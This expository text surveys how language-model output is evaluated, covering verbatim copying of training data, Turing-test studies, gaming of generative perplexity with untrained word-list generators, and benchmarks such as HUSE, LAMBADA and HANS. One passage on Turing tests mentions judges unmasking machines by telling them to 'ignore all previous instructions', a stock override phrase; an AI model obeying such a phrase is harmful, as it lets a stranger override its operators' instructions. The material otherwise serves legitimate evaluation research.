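*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested that year's chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog post. For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of characters that lay inside a run of at least 50 characters found verbatim in 10 terabytes of web text. They used web text because the companies do not publish their training data, so the results are lower bounds.

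The average share was between 7 and 15 per cent, depending on the model, and more than 27 per cent for encyclopedia articles. Aerni and colleagues compared these figures with stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no such run. The average for human film reviews was still above 7 per cent, because some reviewers plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with at least 80 per cent overlap, 101 copied older reviews from the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

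A 50-character match can be a cliché as well as memorised text. To tell the two apart, Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about real events from before and after the end of each model's training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation accounts for a good part of it, and common newspaper phrasing probably for much of the rest. Long copies were rare, with runs of 100 characters in about 2.5 per cent of answers and runs of 1,000 in about 0.01 per cent, although Claude 3 Opus once reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. A prompt that discouraged copying cut the average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models from about 16 to about 6 per cent, but models still occasionally copied 600 or 700 characters.

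In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) set a higher human standard, using book passages, well-known modern poems and famous speeches. Their Creativity Index uses the share of words in a text that are not in any run of L or more words found on the web. If 30 words of a 100-word paragraph are in such runs of five or more words, the share is 0.7 for L = 5. If only 12 are in runs of eight or more, the share is 0.88 for L = 8. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths.

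The human writers scored 66.2 per cent higher on average than models of the period from GPT-3 to LLaMA 2. For novels, the gap was 52.2 per cent when only exact matches counted and 102.5 per cent when close paraphrases were included. So some of the models' apparently new phrasing was a close paraphrase of existing text. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original did not significantly change its score. The study compares models with professional writers and famous speakers, so it does not show that models are less original than most people. However, Aerni and colleagues also found a gap between models and ordinary internet users.

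### Searching the whole training set

A complete search for copied text is possible only when a developer publishes the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One of these models learned from 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest copy that begins at a given word of the model's answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in the index. The longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries. Tracing a whole answer takes about four and a half seconds.

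In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the search found one step of its solution verbatim in the training data. The step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. A student might also have memorised that line. The match shows that the step was not new, but it does not show how the model put the solution together. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

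Exact search can also miss copies that have been altered. This is clearest in computer code, because a copied program still works after every variable is renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such copies and scored it by how near the top of its results the true source appeared. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method, because each new name breaks the match.

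A search for exact matches can miss memorised prose. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely a model is to continue a passage from a book exactly or with at most five small edits. For one passage, the exact continuation had no measurable probability, while the near copies together had a probability of 0.863. Larger models generally memorised more.

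*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised very large parts of some books, and that a single opening passage was enough to reconstruct a highly memorised one. For that book, the model behaved much like the order-2 ABRACADABRA generator. The researchers were trying to extract the text, so this is evidence of what a model has stored, not of how often it copies in normal use.

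Further training can reduce copying. *ParaPO* (2025) trained models not to recite memorised text and measured overlap in their creative writing before and after. In one model, the overlap in 11-grams fell from 16.8 to 12.3 per cent, while the overlap in 5-grams hardly changed. The training seems to have taught the model to depart from a memorised passage after reproducing several words, without changing its use of common phrases.

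### New text can be false and copied text true

OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair is true, and it occurs word for word in the model's training data. The match alone does not show that the statement is true, because web pages also contain false statements, so a reader has to open the source to judge it. Aerni and colleagues found that the chat models reproduced some quotations exactly but credited them to the wrong person or to nobody, so the copied words became part of a false statement.

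*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested for copying in long documents. GPT models wrote full papers from the titles and abstracts of real research papers on language processing. Outside the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the originals, and none with unrelated papers used as a chance baseline. So the models were not copying the originals word for word, even though their training data probably included some of those papers. But the models ran no experiments, so any results beyond those in the abstract were either paraphrased from training data or made up.

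## Judging text by how it reads

Most people who come across a text generator judge it by reading the output and deciding whether a person could have written it, without ever searching the training data. Usenet readers were doing this in 1984. Researchers have organised such judgements into tests, and have also tried to score text with formulas instead of readers. Scores from both readers and formulas reflect real qualities of a text, but a very poor generator can score highly with either.

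### Mark V. Shaney

In 1984 a program was posting under the name Mark V. Shaney in net.singles, a Usenet discussion group for single people. The name is a pun on "Markov chain". Rob Pike of Bell Labs designed the program and Bruce Ellis wrote it, using Markov-chain code by Don Mitchell. It was an order-2 generator that used words as tokens and the group's posts as sample text.

One of Shaney's best-known sentences is "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt." The sequences "recently with a" and "with a grain" are both ordinary English, and because they share two words, the program could move from one to the other. Over longer stretches the subject drifts. One post from that November includes a sentence starting "It looks like Reagan is holding back the arms of the American eating public", and within a few lines it has moved on to pork buns and a caller with a modem.

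Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) describes Mark V. Shaney as an early source of "AI slop". It also says the program probably did not draw its words from plain counts, because Markov models of the period used smoothed ones. But smoothing is mainly useful for scoring text that someone else wrote, and a generator has little need for it. Even without smoothing, the program writes only three-word sequences that occur in its sample, so its last two words always have a row in the table of counts, unless that pair occurs only at the very end of the sample.

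A. K. Dewdney, who wrote about Shaney in Scientific American in 1989, reported that serious users sensed satire and wanted someone to shut the program down, while others asked whether a secret artificial intelligence project was behind the posts. Only "a few" may have believed that Shaney was a real and very troubled person, though nobody counted. Dewdney concluded that if the aim was to pass for a sane writer, the program probably fell short. Later accounts often go further and say that many readers took Shaney for a person.

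These readers saw a name among other names and wondered what sort of person was behind it, not whether it was a program. The posts were on topic because every phrase came from the group itself. Usenet also had plenty of human pranksters. According to Mark Harrison's *The Usenet Handbook*, Pike had earlier started a joke newsgroup in which nine of the ten frequent posters were invented characters whose posts people wrote by hand. In that setting, a rambling post was weak evidence of a machine. The episode shows that an order-2 chain can hold people's attention and start an argument, but not how often readers mistake its text for a person's. Measuring that requires readers who know that some of the texts come from a machine and who have human texts to compare them with.

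### Picking the best of ten

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with *Better language models and their implications*, which included several samples of the model's writing. The most famous continues a prompt about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It reads like a news report, with a named expert and quotations. O'Reilly's *Text Generation*, a textbook chapter, uses it as an example of text "almost indistinguishable from text written by humans". Yet in the opening sentences the scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", and then the article calls them "four-horned".

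OpenAI labelled GPT-2's unicorn story as the result of ten tries. It also said that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, and less often on others. Without that information, a reader would naturally take the story as typical.

If one sample in ten is good, a person who draws ten and shows the best has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one good sample to show (1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65). Selection can also make a table of counts look knowledgeable. Starting from "the", the order-1 cat generator writes the true sentence "the cat ate the rat ." once in 16 tries on average, so ten tries produce it at least once 48 per cent of the time. The table has no information about which of its sentences are true, so that information comes from the person who picks this one out.

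When a person selects from generated text, how much they add depends on how often they choose. Picking one of ten finished articles contributes at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Picking the best of ten continuations after every sentence contributes up to 66 bits over a 20-sentence article, as much as picking one article out of 10^20. Both articles might be labeled "written by a computer with human selection".

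A fair report of samples gives the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of samples and the rule for choosing which to show. The simplest rule is to choose at random. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, generate 1,024 texts with each model and print some that a program picked at random, with stray end-of-text markers left in. Even random samples give only an impression. To learn how often a model writes well, someone has to rate a random set and report the average.

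### Which article did a person write?

In the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers tried to measure how well people could tell machine-written articles from human ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from a news website and had models of several sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. A program selected and formatted the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read the titles, each paired with either the original article or the model's version. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

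The GPT-3 experiment included a deliberately bad generator for comparison, a small model with extra randomness. When its articles were mixed with human ones, readers correctly judged whether a human or a machine wrote each article 86 per cent of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy fell to 52 per cent, and guessing would give 50. In a second experiment, with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52 per cent for GPT-3, compared with 88 per cent for the bad generator.

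Readers found one GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, especially convincing, and only 12 per cent correctly identified it as machine-written. According to the article, an earlier split in 1968 created the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, that church merged with the Methodists in 1968 to form the United Methodist Church. A reader who knew the history could have caught the mistake, but nothing in the style reveals it.

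Unlike the Shaney episode, the experiment had a clear question, human articles for comparison and a baseline that showed the readers were paying attention. But the participants could only read the articles and could not question the writer.

### Questioning the writer

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the person, and must decide which one is. Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human, so 50 per cent means that judges could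 not tell the two apart.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that replies using hand-written rules. All the language models received a short prompt with the game's aim and rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

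| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and fixed 15-minute conversations to check whether five minutes was too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

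ELIZA's score is a check on the judges. A machine might reach 50 per cent because it imitates people well, or because the judges are gullible or guessing, as *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains. Judges who guessed would choose ELIZA half the time. The actual judges chose it only 23 per cent of the time, which means many of them could tell the difference. Guessing pulls scores towards 50 per cent, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent.

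ELIZA's scores cast doubt on the Turing test as a measure of ability. GPT-4o can write an essay or a working program and ELIZA can do neither, yet they scored about the same. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 and several GPT-4 prompts in an earlier version of the game. Some judges in the 2026 study judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI system.

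Instructions to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the network. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The human witnesses received no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played a 19-year-old who uses slang.

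Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks cannot explain a win, because the machine competes with a real person in every game and has to seem more human than half of its opponents to win 50 per cent of the time. This shows that the models are good at seeming human, but not how the judges decided. If the judges relied heavily on style, a machine with a more convincing style could beat a real person.

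The judges' explanations suggest that style mattered a great deal. The most common reasons were about how the witness wrote (27 per cent) and how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few did. Lack of knowledge was one of the best clues that a witness was human.

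Judges who only read transcripts cannot try such tricks. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people read finished transcripts from an earlier Turing test and judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real humans. All these studies used short text conversations between strangers, a limit that *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses. They show that current models can imitate a person the judge doesn't know for 5 to 15 minutes. The result might differ with an hour-long conversation, a judge trained to detect machines, or a judge who knows the person.

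### Two kinds of perplexity

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores. The commonest is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It has two quite different uses:

| | Who wrote the text | Which model predicts it | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People, in text kept out of training | The model under test | The model gives real text a high probability |
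| Generative perplexity | The model under test | A separate scoring model, often GPT-2 | The scoring model finds the output predictable |

A generator that writes mostly gibberish can have an excellent held-out perplexity. Suppose a model predicts human text as well as any model can, and a new generator uses it for only 1 text in 100, chosen at random, and writes gibberish for the rest. The new generator still gives any human text at least one hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it. This adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the text's total log loss, which is 0.0066 bits per token over a text of 1,000 tokens. If the good model had a perplexity of 20, the new generator has a perplexity of at most 20.1.

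A model whose text reads well can also score badly on perplexity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that an otherwise perfect model gets an infinite perplexity if there is one sentence in the test text that it cannot produce. Held-out perplexity measures whether a model covers everything people write, and is barely affected by what else the model writes.

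Generative perplexity has the opposite weakness, because it rewards a program for writing only the most predictable text. The cat generator's own table can serve as the scoring model. Text sampled normally from the generator has a long-run perplexity of about 1.53. If a program repeats "the cat sat on" forever, "cat" and "sat" each add one bit in every four tokens. That averages half a bit per token, for a perplexity of 1.41, which is a better score than the generator's normal output gets.

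The logarithm of generative perplexity is a measure of how far the generator's probabilities are from the scoring model's, plus the entropy of the generator's output, meaning how varied it is. A generator can therefore lower its score by writing more realistic or less varied text. In held-out perplexity, the corresponding entropy is that of the human test text, which is the same for every model.

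### Word lists that score as well as trained models

Generative perplexity became important because of diffusion language models, which start from a scrambled or blank sequence and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers generally can't compute the exact probability that such a model gives to a human text, so they measure the perplexity of its output under another model. Because repetitive text gets low perplexity, they usually also report the variety of tokens within each sample.

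Franca and Tong showed in June 2026 that this safeguard is not enough. They wrote four text generators that need no training and use only lists of common tokens or phrases from a collection of web pages. The scores here come from the paper's October revision, which used GPT-2-large as the scoring model and samples of 1,024 tokens. Higher numbers in the last column mean more varied tokens within a sample.

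| Source | What it writes | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | Text that is much alike from one sample to the next | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| "Periodic" | The 400 commonest tokens in order, again and again | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Left-to-right transformer | Ordinary generated text | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| "Mirror" | 512 random common tokens, then the same 512 again | 40.8 | 5.20 |
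| "Phrase bank" | Random common five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| "Top-k" | Random draws from the 64 commonest tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | Ordinary generated text | 110.5 | 5.64 |

The Periodic generator's output starts with a comma, "the" and a full stop, and continues as a list of common words and word pieces. The generator produces the same text every time, yet this text scores almost as well as human writing and better than all but one of the twelve trained models. On a second collection of short news texts, a version with 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

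The likely explanation is that GPT-2 can copy from its context window. Once the list starts again, the model can predict each token from the list's first appearance. The score of 19.6 is equivalent to about 4,400 bits for the whole sample. If the repeats added no bits, the first 400 tokens averaged about 11 bits each, so the list would have been nearly unpredictable to GPT-2 the first time. Shorter lists repeat more often, and some scored between 4.7 and 7.1, far better than human text, with as much variety as the trained models' output.

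Franca and Tong also prove that this problem affects every method that scores one text at a time. A generator's average score can never be higher than the score of its best text, so it does best by producing that text every time. A human reader who sees one sample from each generator cannot notice the repetition.

Nine people compared 35-word excerpts from the twelve trained models and from real web pages, making 300 choices in total. The real text came third, behind two diffusion models. Each source appeared in only 40 to 50 comparisons, so the order near the top is uncertain. Excerpts this short can show whether the grammar is right, but not whether an argument holds together.

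Perplexity is still informative when nobody is trying to exploit it. Generative perplexity ranked the twelve trained models in nearly the same order as the preferences of Nemotron, a large language model that Franca and Tong used as a judge (correlation 0.90). Measures that compare a collection of samples with a collection of human texts rejected all four untrained generators.

### Fluent text that contradicts itself

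Predictability can also miss faults that a careful reader would notice. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (September 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues damaged copies of 500 human-written passages in nine ways. Some copies contradicted themselves, some reversed cause and effect, and others had their sentences or words in random order. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the same passages without changing the meaning.

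Their own measure, CHORD, puts each passage into a prompt that asks a language model to sum it up in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. The program ignores whatever word the model would choose and records the list of numbers inside the network at that point. It then compares the lists for the generated texts with the lists for human texts:

distance = (average similarity between human texts) + (average similarity between generated texts) − 2 × (average similarity between a human and a generated text)

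If the two collections are alike, the three averages are nearly equal and the distance is close to zero. A generator that writes the same good passage every time has a large distance, because its texts are much more similar to each other than to the human ones.

The next table shows how much some of the changes shifted each measure. The unit is the normal variation between two sets of untouched human text, so a shift of 1 is within the usual range.

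| Change to the passages | Perplexity under GPT-2 | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction added | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentences in random order | 7.4 | 358 |
| Words in random order | 46.9 | 740 |

Contradictions changed perplexity no more than harmless paraphrases did. A contradiction usually needs only a few ordinary words, and GPT-2 assigns them about the same probability as the original ones. Perplexity was also 6.7 for text by GPT-2-large and 18.9 for human text, which would mean that GPT-2 wrote much better than people if lower perplexity meant better writing. By CHORD, human text was closest to the human reference, followed by GPT-2's text and then text from four diffusion models.

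To check this ranking, two people compared 60 pairs of passages without knowing their sources. Each pair consisted of a human passage and a generated one of 120 to 190 tokens. The judges agreed on 49 of the 60. Against the diffusion models, they preferred the human text in 89 per cent of judgements and the generated text in 9 per cent. Against the two GPT-2 models, they preferred the human text in 48 per cent and the generated text in 33 per cent. The remaining judgements were ties.

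Even this small study shows a clear gap between people and the diffusion models, but not between people and GPT-2. It had only 20 GPT-2 pairs, and the uncertainty range for the human lead over GPT-2 runs from −20 to +48 percentage points. A larger set of existing judgements, 3,240 comparisons of text from eight GPT-2 set-ups, gives CHORD stronger support. CHORD's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with people's views on which text made sense, though perplexity also reached 0.88.

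One of the diffusion models wrote that "Conservatives had a greater share of Labour's support in the chambers". The sentence is grammatical and sounds like political reporting, but the claim makes no sense because the Conservatives and Labour are rival parties. CHORD should help to catch such faults across a collection of texts. Liu and colleagues warn that coherent text can still be inaccurate.

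### Combining readers with probabilities

Human judges and held-out perplexity miss different faults. A reader notices gibberish but not when a program copies its training text or always writes the same few sentences. Held-out perplexity penalises a program that cannot write most of what people write, but hardly penalises occasional gibberish. HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a score Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines the two methods.

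It starts from an ideal version of the Turing test. A coin toss decides whether a text comes from a person or from the model, and a judge has to say which. The best possible judge knows how likely people are to write this text and how likely the model is to write it. Since both sources are equally common,

probability that a person wrote it = p(human) / (p(human) + p(model))

and the judge should answer "a person" whenever p(human) is the larger. No other fact about the text can improve the decision. The ideal score is twice this judge's error rate. It is 1 if the judge can only guess and 0 if the judge is always right.

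If people write 100 different headlines equally often, and a model has memorised one of them and writes nothing else, an ordinary reader finds every headline natural and has to guess, so the model seems perfect. The ideal judge knows which headline the model writes and answers "the model" whenever it appears. That answer is wrong only when a person wrote the headline, which happens once in 200 rounds, so the score, which is twice the error rate, is 0.01. The generator that writes gibberish 99 times out of 100 also gets 0.01, because the judge recognises all the gibberish.

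In practice, the model's probability for a sentence is available from the model, but nobody can look up p(human). Hashimoto and colleagues replaced it with the average rating of 20 online workers, who scored how "typical" each sentence was from 1 to 5. On sentences from the website Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence really occurred. Each sentence then has two numbers:

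1. the logarithm of the model's probability, divided by the length of the sentence;
2. the average typicality rating.

They collected 100 human and 100 model sentences for each task. A simple program guessed the source of each sentence from the 16 other sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. HUSE is twice the program's error rate. Repeating the procedure with only the ratings gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop when the program also sees the model's probabilities must come from a lack of diversity, so

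HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

| Task and method | HUSE | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
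| Story endings copied from the training set | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Lowering the temperature raised the headlines' score from 0.58 to 0.92 when only ratings were counted. When the model's probabilities were included, the total score halved, because the model had almost stopped producing many of the headlines that people write. At the lower temperature, for example, it gave an extremely low probability to "NFL's Bills shake up front office", the newspaper's headline for a story about the dismissal of the Buffalo Bills' president.

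The last row shows a program that copies. It took the most relevant ending from the training set, and raters preferred these human-written endings to the neural model's. Its HUSE score was zero because a classifier could always tell the copied sentences from new human ones. Searching the training text for matches detects copying directly, whereas HUSE detects it through the narrow range of sentences a copying program can write.

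A low HUSE score proves that a model's text differs from people's, but a high score doesn't prove that the two match, because a better judge might still find a difference. The best score in the study was 0.86, for single sentences from a model trained on news text, and it doesn't measure whether the sentences would fit together in an article. HUSE also needs the model's probabilities, which developers do not always provide.

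Typicality ratings are also limited by what the raters know. The ideal judge would catch a false sentence that no informed person writes, because its p(human) would be close to zero. But if a model gives the wrong year for a church merger in an otherwise ordinary sentence, raters who don't know the right year will find it as typical as the correct one.

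## Testing for a right answer instead of fluent text

Only a reader who knew the history could catch the mistake in GPT-3's article about the Methodists. An evaluator can avoid depending on readers' knowledge by asking a question with a known answer and checking the output against it. Task performance is how often the output is correct, regardless of how it reads.

Given "the cat ate the", the order-1 cat generator writes "cat", "mat" or "rat". All three make a grammatical sentence, so a judge of style would accept any of them. Only "rat" is true in the sample's story, and the generator writes it a quarter of the time, so it scores 25 per cent. Picking one of the three nouns with equal probability would score about 33 per cent. The order-2 generator always writes "rat" and scores 100 per cent, but only because it has the sentence stored. A task score therefore needs a baseline, to show what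 score is possible without skill, and a check on whether the answers were in the training text.

### A last word that needs the whole passage

Language models of the mid-2010s relied heavily on the few words just before the one they were predicting. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test in which those few words are not enough. The task is to guess the last word of a passage from an unpublished novel. In one passage, a woman tells a man that he only has to click the shutter. In the final sentence he throws his cigarette away and takes the ___. The missing word is "camera", which a reader could not work out from the final sentence alone.

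They chose the passages in four steps:

1. A program discarded any passage where one of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of at least 0.00175.
2. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the word exactly.
3. A second person had to do the same.
4. Up to ten more people saw only the final sentence. If any of them guessed the word, the passage was out.

About one in 25 of the passages shown to people passed the filter, which left 10,022. For comparison, Paperno and colleagues drew 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels. The table gives the percentage of last words that each method guessed correctly.

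| Method | LAMBADA | Unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random word from the passage | 1.6 | 0 |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3 | 0 |
| n-gram counts | 0.1 | 19.1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0 | 15.4 |
| LSTM | 0 | 21.9 |

The n-gram model and the LSTM correctly predicted about a fifth of the last words in ordinary passages but almost none in LAMBADA. Picking a capitalised word at random from the LAMBADA passage worked better. It was right about one time in 14, because nearly half the missing words are names and more than 80 per cent of the missing words occur earlier in the passage.

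The zeros arose partly because step 1 removed the passages that simple models found easy, so they are little evidence of how well these models predicted text in general. But people could still solve the remaining passages, which shows that the models' success on ordinary passages came from nearby words. When Paperno and colleagues gave extra probability to words already in the passage, the n-gram model's perplexity improved from 3,125 to 768, but it still guessed only 0.1 per cent of the words correctly.

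### GPT-2 without training for the task

Three years later, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA "zero-shot", with a prompt but no further training for the task. It guessed 52.7 per cent of the last words correctly, up from 19 per cent for the best earlier language model. Most of its wrong guesses were sensible next words that could not end the sentence. Barring very common words, which seldom come last, raised the score to 63.2 per cent.

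Results on other tasks were much weaker. GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. A program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", gets about 1 per cent, while systems that could search for documents got 30 to 50 per cent. GPT-2 was more accurate when it gave its answer a high probability, and it was right 63 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of questions where that probability was highest. But eight of its 30 most probable answers were wrong. It gave "California" as the largest US state by area and "Montana" as the state on Montana's western border, in both cases naming a state, as the question required, but the wrong one.

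For translation, Radford and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many n-grams a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English. From English into French it scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Its training text contained very little French, so it did better when writing English.

To prompt a summary of a news story, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after the article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read" and often comes before a short version of a text online. They scored each result by how many words and word sequences it shared with a human summary.

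| Source of the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Best trained system | 32.8 |
| The article's first three sentences | 31.6 |
| GPT-2, with "TL;DR:" | 21.4 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 21.0 |
| GPT-2, without "TL;DR:" | 15.0 |

GPT-2's output looked like summaries of news articles, but it often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Scored by word overlap with a reference summary, it barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. This score is crude, because a good summary in different words scores low. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy, where the random sentences have an advantage because they are the journalist's own.

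The same network, GPT-2, wrote the unicorn story that made it famous. A made-up story can continue in thousands of acceptable ways, but a summary of a car crash has to give the right number of cars.

### GPT-3's sums

Arithmetic is a good test for a text generator because each answer is either right or wrong and a program can produce as many new questions as needed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each type, with and without solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage correct. The figures for prompts without examples are as listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

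| Digits in each number | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 |

GPT-3 might have memorised the sums from web pages. To check, OpenAI searched the training data for all 2,000 three-digit additions, written either as "A + B =" or as "A plus B". The search found 17 of them, and only 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17, they would account for less than one point of its 80 per cent score. The search could have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns in a table. But GPT-3's mistakes are also evidence against memorisation, because it often failed to carry a 1, and recalling a stored sum would not produce that error. For example, a model that misses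 a carry might answer 833 to 487 + 356 instead of 843.

Guessing a three-digit sum succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so GPT-3's score of 80 per cent is strong evidence that it had learned something about adding. But it had not learned the whole method. Its score fell from perfect on two-digit sums to about one right answer in eleven on five-digit sums, while a program that adds column by column does equally well on both.

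Readers could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and they would not have noticed its mistakes in five-digit sums either, since a wrong total looks just like a right one. Its prose also gave little indication of how well it would do on other tasks. It scored 65 per cent on word-analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, where the average applicant scored 57 per cent. But when asked to correct words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects", it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, even with 100 examples in the prompt. One likely reason is that GPT-3 reads pieces of words as single tokens and does not receive their letters separately.

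### Right answers by the wrong route

Radford and colleagues noticed that when GPT-2 answered questions about a document, it often responded to a "who" question with a name from the document. This gives the right answer fairly often, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the model understood the document or just picked a name from it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test to expose a similar shortcut. In the task they examined, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first guarantees the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" guarantees "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words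 but means that the judge paid the actor.

In MNLI, a standard training collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the rule applies to 2,419 pairs and gives the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89 per cent. A network that adopts the rule is therefore rarely penalised for it in training. Test questions from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because they follow the same pattern.

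The new test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The lazy rule, or a narrower version of it, is right for half of them and wrong for the rest. McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, a transformer from Google that learns from text by filling in hidden words.

| Test | BERT | The four networks in general |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI's own test questions | 84% | High scores |
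| HANS pairs where the rule is right | Nearly all correct | Nearly all correct |
| HANS pairs where the rule is wrong | Far below 50% | Mostly under 10% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on HANS. A score near zero is more informative, because a program can only be wrong that consistently if it follows a rule. When the second sentence of a pair only swapped the people in the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT was wrong every time. Online workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both halves.

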